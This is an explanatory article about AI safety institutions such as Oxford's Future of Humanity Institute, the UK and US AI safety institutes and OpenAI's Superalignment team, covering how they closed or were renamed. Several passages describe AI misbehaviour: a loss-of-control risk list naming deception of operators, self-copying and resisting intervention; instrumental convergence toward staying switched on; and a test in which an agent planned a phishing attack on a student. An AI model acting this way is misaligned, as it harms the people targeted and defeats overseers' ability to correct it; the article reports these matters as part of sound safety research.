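# What survives when AI safety institutions are closed, reorganized or renamed

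## What AI safety institutions are and how they end

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. AI safety institutions are the organizations that do this work: research institutes at universities, teams inside the companies that build AI and, since 2023, offices of national governments. Few are old, and several of the best known have closed or changed their names. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, one of the first, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dissolved its most prominent safety team ten months after announcing it. The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both institutes have since changed their names.

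### What the work consists of

Part of the work is technical research into how reliably AI systems do what their makers intend (alignment), how people could restrain a system that does not (control), and what a criminal could do with a system. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas the new institute would test for: capabilities that help people do damage, for instance in cyberattacks or biology; effects on society, including manipulation and biased reasoning; weak safeguards; and loss of control, where a system deceives its operators, copies itself or resists attempts to intervene. The paper acknowledges that the existence of some of these risks is contentious.

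The rest of the work, usually called AI governance, concerns rules, policy and the conduct of the companies and states that build AI. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history of FHI, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute took up governance because, even if somebody solved the technical problem, getting developers to build and release safe systems would still be a separate problem.

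### Three kinds of home

A university institute offers researchers time and some protection. FHI's founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures, but the protection was incomplete. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

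A safety team inside an AI company can study a system while colleagues are still training it, and it can use the company's computers. The team is not a separate legal entity, so management can reassign its members or disband it without a formal closure. Outsiders also have trouble checking its findings. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results.

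That complaint was part of the case for government institutes. Another part was that tests bearing on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The British body, now the AI Security Institute, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

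### Testing a model before its release

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine an AI model before its public release, is the activity most closely tied to the government institutes. It starts when a company grants access to the model. Three months after its launch, the British institute explained that it could not test every model and so chose which to test by estimated risk, considering how much computing power was used to train a model and how accessible it would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

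Testers begin with automated question sets, which cover many topics in little depth. One early set had 101 questions in microbiology, and over two years the models' accuracy on it rose from about 5% to 60%. Human experts use the results to decide which areas to examine more closely. They then probe what the model can do and try to break its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Uplift studies measure how much more a malicious user could do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a goal. In one demonstration, which the institute prepared with the research organization METR, the only instruction was to steal a student's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student and drafted the email, but failed to set up an account to send it from.

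Those models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable. The methods are still being developed. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US agency NIST asked for public comment on draft guidance for uplift studies as recently as November.

The British AI Safety Institute never had power over whether a company released a model. It said that it would not declare any system safe and that the company remained responsible for the release decision. It kept the details of its methods confidential and planned to publish only some of its results. Because companies provide their models voluntarily, an institute could keep all its staff and still lose the ability to do this work if companies stopped sending it models.

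### Host, funder, political patron and mandate

The host is the larger body (university, company or government department) that legally contains an institution and controls its hiring, money or contracts. The funder provides the money and may be separate from the host. FHI's host was Oxford, acting through its Faculty of Philosophy. Its largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which granted it £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, much of that grant went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

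Government bodies also depend on a political patron, the minister, president or official whose backing gives them their standing. The British institute's first patron was the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who announced it in October 2023. In a letter to a parliamentary committee a week later, his technology secretary called it "a more permanent structure" than the taskforce it replaced (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The institute survived Sunak's departure from office the following summer. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the technology department, the institute's first host (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, is now part of the Cabinet Office.

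An institution's mandate is the official statement of what it should work on. The British institute's first mandate was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A mandate can change while the staff stay, so the survival of an organization may be weak evidence that its work has survived.

### Closing, dissolving, renaming, repurposing, leaving

Closure means that an institution ends without a legal successor. FHI is a clear example. On 16 April 2024, a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

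A company can dissolve a team and keep operating. OpenAI did this in May 2024 with its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people.

In a spin-out, a team leaves its host and becomes a separate legal organization. FHI's AI governance group left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Renaming, in the strict sense, changes only the name. The American body's renaming in autumn 2026 came close to this. Under its previous name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its stated role was to be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems" (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence almost unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI". The likely reason is a presidential order of 29 September, which the White House's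 *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The order went to all departments and agencies, though some still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

Repurposing changes an institution's mandate but keeps its staff or legal entity. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium on AI guidelines and standards and gave the group broader goals, including AI innovation and adoption, as The National (2026) reported.

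Renaming and repurposing are easy to confuse, and officials have reasons to encourage the confusion. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the minister promised that its work "won't change". But the press release that quoted him, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also said the institute would not focus on bias. That excluded at least one existing line of work from its focus, because a year earlier the institute had published tests of whether models gave teenagers different career advice depending on their parents' wealth.

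When the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, observers disagreed about which kind of change it was. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. To settle this, one has to find out what the staff worked on afterwards, because comparing the two mandates is not enough.

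### What can outlast an institution

Six things can survive an ending, and they need not survive together.

- People. The evidence is names: who did the work before, who does the same kind of work afterwards, and whether they still do it together. A team that moves as a unit keeps more than the same individuals spread across six employers, and a headcount hides the difference. Leaders can also come and go while the body remains. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's own director continued to oversee it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
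- Ideas and research agendas. Ough credits FHI with the concept of existential risk, the possibility that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. Citations from FHI's lifetime show that the idea had influence. For persistence, the test is whether other people build on it after April 2024.
- Software and data, which need maintainers. The AI Security Institute releases its testing software, Inspect, as open source, so others could in principle keep it going. Recent updates and outside users would show that they do. Web pages decay faster: Sandberg's footnotes send the reader to Internet Archive copies of many of FHI's own announcements.
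- Agreements and access. In the United States these may take the form of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. A contract still in force under the new name is some evidence, and a test carried out before a model's release is better. Tests of freely downloadable models do not count here. The NIST page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model of that sort. It shows that the staff can still test, and leaves open whether American companies still let them in early.
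- Money. What matters is money that the people doing the work can spend. FHI's unspent grant is the warning against counting announcements.
- Legal authority. The strongest form is statutory footing, meaning existence and powers laid down in an act of the legislature, so that a minister alone cannot end them. The evidence is the text of the law. The British institute began with little to pass on, since its founding paper made information-sharing voluntary and stated that it was not a regulator.

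### The counterfactual

Showing that an institution mattered requires knowing what would have happened if it had never existed, not just that something persisted.

Suppose an institute trains ten young researchers and then closes, and five years later eight of them lead projects elsewhere. The institute's training, or the introductions it made among them, may have helped, and without it some might have left the field. But the institute also picked able people, who tend to do well anyway, so the eight successes alone don't show how much it mattered. A fairer test is to compare the ten with the applicants the institute almost hired. If eight in ten of those applicants lead similar projects, the institute probably made little difference to careers, whereas if only two in ten do, it probably made a good deal.

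Nobody has such a comparison group for FHI. From 2018 it ran a programme that gave promising researchers two years at the institute, and Sandberg writes that its junior staff have "gone on to great things". That is consistent with either explanation. He is more cautious about ideas, granting that FHI was often not the only early actor and that associates outside it frequently did most of the work of building a field. Judging whether a closure did harm requires a different comparison, with the same institution left open.

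### Main events, 2005 to December 2026

Sources differ on a few dates. For example, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) puts the British institute's renaming in January 2025, but the government announced it on 14 February.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
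| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, launches |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses; the Future Fund's staff resign |
| April 2023 | The UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, begins work |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team |
| November 2023 | The UK and US governments announce their AI Safety Institutes' launch plans at the time of the Bletchley Park summit |
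| December 2023 | ARC Evals, newly separate from the Alignment Research Center, takes the name METR |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team |
| August 2024 | The US institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI |
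| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that the US institute will become CAISI |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall becomes director of CAISI |
| May 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Consortium drops "Safety" from its name |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation |
| 21 July 2026 | The UK government announces the end of its technology department |
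| 24 July 2026 | The UK government assigns the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

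## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

FHI began as a three-year project. Its founder, Nick Bostrom, was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy by 2003. A colleague told him that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, planned to fund research at the university, and Bostrom took his case to the development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter that draws on interviews with former staff. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's institute.

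FHI's funding and administration came from different parts of Oxford. Martin's money came through the interdisciplinary school now named after him, which wanted long-range research that policymakers could use. The Faculty of Philosophy controlled appointments. Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, writes that candidates had to make sense to the faculty members from outside the institute on its hiring panels. Senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty were almost impossible to hire. This was awkward because FHI wanted economists and computer scientists as well as philosophers.

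### Money and growth

In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or concentration, with a grant from the European Union. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people and how humans might fail to control them. It was a bestseller, and larger grants followed.

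From 2005 to 2016 the Martin School supplied about 60% of FHI's main funding, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each. The sums Sandberg lists for the three add up to roughly £4.2 million. Researchers at FHI also won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and later €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and the private donors had given in eleven years.

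FHI grew from three salaried researchers and a director to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. According to Ough, it was by then larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Most of these people were on short contracts. Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss staff, so Bostrom hired people for two or three years at a time and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered about 30% of them an extension. This let him take risks on unusual candidates, but it also forced FHI to keep hiring to stay the same size.

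### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough says the university imposed the hiring freeze late that year, whereas Sandberg says the faculty imposed both freezes. Former staff say the freeze applied only to FHI and that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, kept recruiting.

With such short contracts, the freeze was almost a closure. If only 30% of contracts continued and nobody new arrived, a staff of 40 would fall to about 12 within three years without any dismissals. The actual decline didn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions.

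The funding freeze also kept FHI from expanding a Covid-19 forecasting project worldwide. Jan Kulveit, who had led the project, wanted to extend it before a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered a grant that would have paid for outside software engineers, among other things, but accepting it proved too difficult under the university's procedures.

The AI governance group, now GovAI, left in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's two-year programme for young researchers, resigned that August. In his letter to Bostrom, which he showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized him as a manager for delegating badly, communicating little with his staff, and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively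 by about a year.

Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022. By then, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. The faculty lent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

Senior staff considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university altogether, and hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could direct only the research. They also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff told Ough was badly received. The move to Physics got as far as discussions, and FHI staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it. Staff hesitated to leave the university because they valued the Oxford name.

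In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologized and repudiated the email, but some of his own staff disapproved of the apology too. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. Meanwhile, Ough heard, the university refused to discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 an official told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

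In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has given little explanation. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to organize its research and had decided to close the institute. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been "difficult". Bostrom reports that the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But this explains very little, since a university chooses how much of its capacity to devote to an institute.

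According to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom blames a clash of cultures. He told Ough that the faculty thought in terms of permanent teaching subjects and would replace a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another, while FHI changed its subjects as its priorities changed. He wishes he had ended the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

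Sandberg also blames the bureaucracy. An administrator counted 308 emails before FHI could spend one small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. But he also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, several times misjudging how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too big for one.

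Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator at the institute, went further in an online discussion that Ough quotes, writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty with the bill. Another former administrator, Carrick Flynn, posting as carrickflynn, compared managing relations with the faculty to standing between two belt grinders. He divided the blame differently but urged readers to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously.

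The conflict between FHI and the faculty may have been nobody's fault. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty measured success by well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI measured it by ideas that could improve the world. While FHI depended on academic grants, it had to produce what the faculty valued. Open Philanthropy's money, which came with few conditions, removed that pressure, and the faculty then had less reason to think it benefited from FHI's growth.

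Some outsiders thought Oxford was right to close FHI. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one participant argued that FHI had blurred the line between inquiry and activism, and cited its proposal for a national biosecurity institute. Another replied that social scientists often publish policy proposals, many of them more controversial. That seems a fair defense of the proposal, but it doesn't answer the broader complaint.

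Press coverage focused on reputation. Cherwell mentioned the email and also the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose fraud had embarrassed effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. FHI staff had helped found the movement, and from 2021 the institute shared a building with several effective altruist organizations. The Guardian called Bostrom "Elon Musk-backed" in its headline, based on one donation.

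The dates suggest that reputation was not the original cause, since the freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and the email came out. One person in the forum thread, who took part in a review of FHI's position at Oxford before the email affair, describes relations as "already highly dysfunctional" at that point. Reputation could still have played a part in the final decision, which the faculty announced within about a year of both scandals. Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the decision, and the university said no, though it would probably have said so even if it had.

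Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. Several staff date the worst of the trouble to 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty. Timpson declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with its standard statement. FHI and the faculty were certainly in conflict, but nobody outside the faculty can tell why it imposed its restrictions. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed the faculty had designed them to stifle FHI. They could also have come from a small office that could no longer cope with a large and careless institute.

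In 2019, five years before FHI closed, its staff listed things that might end the institute and voted on them. Many of the entries were some form of trouble with the administration.

### Where the staff went

Nine former members have a later position or project on record. One of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, left for Cambridge long before the institute closed, and his forum profile, under the name Sean_o_h, lists his current job.

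| Name | Role at FHI | Later post or project | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Founder and director | Principal researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative | *FHI has shut down yesterday*, 2024 |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher, 2006 to 2024 | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm | Ough, 2025 |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher, author of *The Precipice* | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School; by 2025 Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit | Ough, 2024 and 2025 |
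| Fin Moorhouse | Research scholar | Forethought | Ough, 2025 |
| Eric Drexler | Engineer, nanotechnology pioneer | AI governance and strategy (no employer named) | Ough, 2025 |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher | Co-founder of a start-up developing safe AI | Ough, 2025 |
| Jan Leike | AI safety researcher | Head of alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Ough, 2024 |
| Katja Grace | Surveys of AI experts | Started the project that became AI Impacts | Ough, 2024 |
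| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator | Director, AI:Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | Sean_o_h, 2026 |

All nine went on working on advanced AI or on humanity's long-term future. This may overstate how many alumni stayed in the field, because journalists and colleagues keep track of people who stay and lose sight of those who leave. Nine is also less than a quarter of the number of staff FHI had at its peak, and a smaller share of everyone who spent time there over 19 years. Ough writes that dozens of other alumni work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but he does not name them.

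The table also shows that only Ord and Moorhouse share an employer. The governance researchers scattered less because they had left as a group in 2021, although some later moved on, including Jade Leung, who joined the British AI Safety Institute.

### Four ideas and where they live now

In its farewell message, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shut Down*, FHI described itself as "involved in the germination of" a long list of ideas. Four of them have fared differently since the institute closed.

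**Existential risk.** People had worried about human extinction before, but FHI made it a subject that academics could study together. A 2008 conference and a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gathered specialists on asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics who had mostly worked separately. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in Cambridge in 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director, and is still operating.

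People also still argue with FHI's results. In 2010 Bostrom, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković described a bias they called the anthropic shadow. A catastrophe that kills everyone on a planet leaves nobody to study the record, so survivors who count past disasters on their own planet may underestimate the danger. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a 2024 paper listed in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, replies to their argument.

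The field has critics from within. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its work was low quality. She thinks it is a mistake to treat AI, disease and climate as separate existential risks, and would instead study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. For instance, factory farming makes pandemics more frequent, and better protective equipment doesn't change that. FHI people usually answer that such work is worthwhile but that a small institute is unlikely to get quick results from it.

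*Superintelligence* relies mainly on two arguments. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different goals give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Together, they suggest that dangerous behaviour could be common unless designers prevent it.

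Laboratories and testing offices now use these arguments. The British government's 2023 list of loss-of-control risks includes self-copying and resistance to human intervention, two behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts. Elliott Thornley worked at the Global Priorities Institute in 2024 and 2025 on how to build an agent that will not resist being shut down.

FHI also produced some of the opposition. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from many specialized services, without building a single agent with its own goals. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that AI did seem to be heading towards many systems rather than one that takes over the world, but that this could still change. Ough also raises the possibility that Bostrom's vivid account of what superintelligence could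 do encouraged the executives who are now trying to build it, which would mean that an institute's ideas can do harm after it closes.

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper to describe true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a recipe for a pathogen. Colleagues applied the idea to biotechnology in 2019, and FHI staff advised other organizations on what information to withhold. A related FHI idea, the unilateralist's curse, explains how a dangerous result can get published even when everyone means well. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish such a result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and it rises with the number of laboratories.

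This idea is the hardest of the four to trace. The British institute withholds the details of its test methods for reasons similar to Bostrom's, but governments kept secrets long before 2011, and nothing shows that he influenced the policy. The influence of research on the unilateralist's curse is easier to trace. In 2025, a group of psychologists, including one from the Global Priorities Institute, wrote a paper on how people make unilateral decisions.

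**AI governance.** Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to start a governance programme and published a research agenda the next year. His colleagues and their collaborators wrote about China's AI capabilities and the malicious use of AI. They also proposed a windfall clause, under which companies would share extreme profits from AI with the rest of humanity. Grace's survey of AI researchers, another early project, ran again in 2022 and 2023, and respondents expected human-level AI sooner each time.

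AI governance has survived best. Its main home is GovAI, which was already a separate legal entity three years before FHI closed, and think tanks and government institutes in several countries now do similar work. In its farewell message, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, FHI took comfort that such topics were no longer just "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

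### The loss of a shared place

Topics that AI companies and governments want to fund are now studied elsewhere. FHI also supported topics that nobody else wanted yet. Its staff studied how a brain might run as software, why nobody has seen any aliens, and how long a civilization can last. AI governance was once just as marginal, and in the early years few people could have predicted which of these subjects would matter.

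The staff did much of this work in conversation. The central room had whiteboards on nearly every wall, and people left interesting notes up for days so that others could add to them. Researchers from new fields visited to talk and to meet each other, and Sandberg counts hosting them among FHI's key roles. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who visited only twice, mourned "a uniquely powerful and creative research environment" on his blog that week. The loss he describes was real, but it had begun before the closure. After FHI moved to new premises in 2021, it no longer had the whiteboard room, and senior staff came in less often.

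Several organizations took over parts of the institute's work. Forethought reunited some of the former staff in Oxford, outside the university, to study the transition to superintelligent AI. Sandberg apparently has as much freedom at Mimir as he had at the institute. Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative had a name in April 2024 but apparently no website. Admirers of the institute proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California.

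Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough remarks that it sounded much like FHI, but with an entirely new staff and far more deference to classical philosophy. The announcement is good evidence that Oxford did not object to the subject. It is weaker evidence about whether the lab would tolerate researchers who spend a month on a topic as unusual as interstellar war.

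No published account up to 2026 describes a successor that has FHI's range and comes close to its former size. In a speech to colleagues in an Oxford pub after the closure, Toby Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that particular kind of organization, and that perhaps this was all right.

### Sandberg's advice to anyone starting another FHI

Sandberg ends his history with guidance for imitators. Most practically, he thinks long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's experience supports this. In its early years, the institute chased academic grants and drifted into work it did not consider important, and in 2018 it had millions that it had not spent.

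He would hire across disciplines, not insist on credentials, tolerate eccentrics, and look for operations staff who are curious about the research. Many of FHI's best administrators joined in the discussions and helped write papers. He would hold few planning meetings, since most of FHI's meetings were for talking about ideas.

Sandberg advises new institutes to build a protective bubble around their researchers, but also not to neglect institutional politics. The institute and its host both need to gain from the arrangement and to know that they do, and somebody has to translate between them. FHI built the bubble but neglected the politics. Sandberg lists organizational politics among the things FHI deliberately played down, a few lines after warning others not to ignore it. These aims are in tension, but an institute can achieve both if someone other than the researchers handles the diplomacy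 and has the standing to make promises on their behalf.

His recommendation of short contracts deserves more doubt than he gives it. They helped FHI take risks and part with people who did not fit, but they also gave the faculty an easy way to close the institute, by stopping hiring and waiting for contracts to expire. Another institute could copy the practice safely if it were a separate legal entity, but inside a university its survival would depend on whoever approves the next appointment.

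Sandberg admits that structure may matter less than any of this suggests. He quotes a former member who credits FHI's success to rare people and a particular culture, and who says that an administrator who copied the organization chart would be practising a cargo cult. Sandberg's own test for a new institute is to ask what important topics it should aim at. He also finds some consolation in the timing of FHI's closure, writing that the institute "did not live past its time", whereas many organizations forget their purpose and go on consuming resources.

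### The Global Priorities Institute, 2018 to 2025

For a year after FHI closed, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seemed to show that an institute with strange questions could survive at Oxford if it behaved like an academic one. GPI was founded in 2018 and studied how to do the most good, with philosophers, economists and psychologists on its staff. It shared many of FHI's interests and had the same host. In his 2025 book, Ough wrote that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand.

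The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, according to its own history, which gives no reason for the closure.

The Global Priorities Institute had done much of what FHI neglected. Under its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, it built a community of academics in philosophy and economics, as her successor, Vivalt, recalls in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, which Bowerman said the faculty valued. It ran 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, and its training programme for young economists placed 14 of them at universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

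The institute also had donors. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for its operating costs, in addition to earlier support in February 2023. Part of the money went through an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation, and part through the university. There is no record of whether donors were willing to continue funding the institute in 2025.

Without a stated reason, GPI's end doesn't show that Oxford is hostile to such work. The university may have decided to close it, but the staff may equally have chosen to leave, or the money may have run out. The case does weaken the belief that good manners and publishing in good journals would have saved FHI. They may be why GPI could hire while FHI could not, but GPI lasted only seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

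The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed in a more orderly way than FHI. Anyone can still download its research agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology, along with lists of its publications and of topics that need more work. Its researchers had papers in press when it closed, and Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by three of them, the same year. Will MacAskill, its best-known philosopher, had already joined Forethought. GPI also offered a mailing list that would announce any future project continuing its mission.

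## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within days of the team's two leaders leaving. It could disband a team without any formal closure, whereas Oxford took about four years to wind down FHI.

### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who had earlier worked at FHI. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it.

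The Superalignment team was worried about how companies train AI to behave. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, people will have to guess how to rate it.

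The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and said that a solution would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, comes mostly from specialized chips that every team in an AI company competes for. Leike called the promised share "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of his alignment team joined the new one.

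The plan was to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. OpenAI needed three things to get there:

1. A training method that works on tasks people cannot judge well. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how a model applies what it learned from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
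2. A way to check the result, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. A test of the whole process. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

Leike argued that nobody needed to know yet how to align a system vastly smarter than people. Researchers only had to align the next generation of models, which could then help with the generation after it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and attention but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. An automated researcher is useful only if people can trust its work, and much of alignment research is meant to make that kind of trust in capable AI systems possible.

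### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's main published result came out in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. No superhuman AI existed for people to supervise, so they had a small model supervise a large one.

1. Train a small model on a task using correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
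2. Train a large model on those flawed labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task. This is the ceiling.

The researchers then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 60% and recover none of it.

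The student is trained to copy the labels, so it isn't obvious that it should ever do better than them. The team's explanation was that a large model has already learned most of the relevant knowledge from the text it was first trained on, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, not teach it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of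 the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%.

Two simple changes helped. The first rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even where it disagreed with the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The second used a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This improved the chess results but did little for language questions and nothing for predicting preferences.

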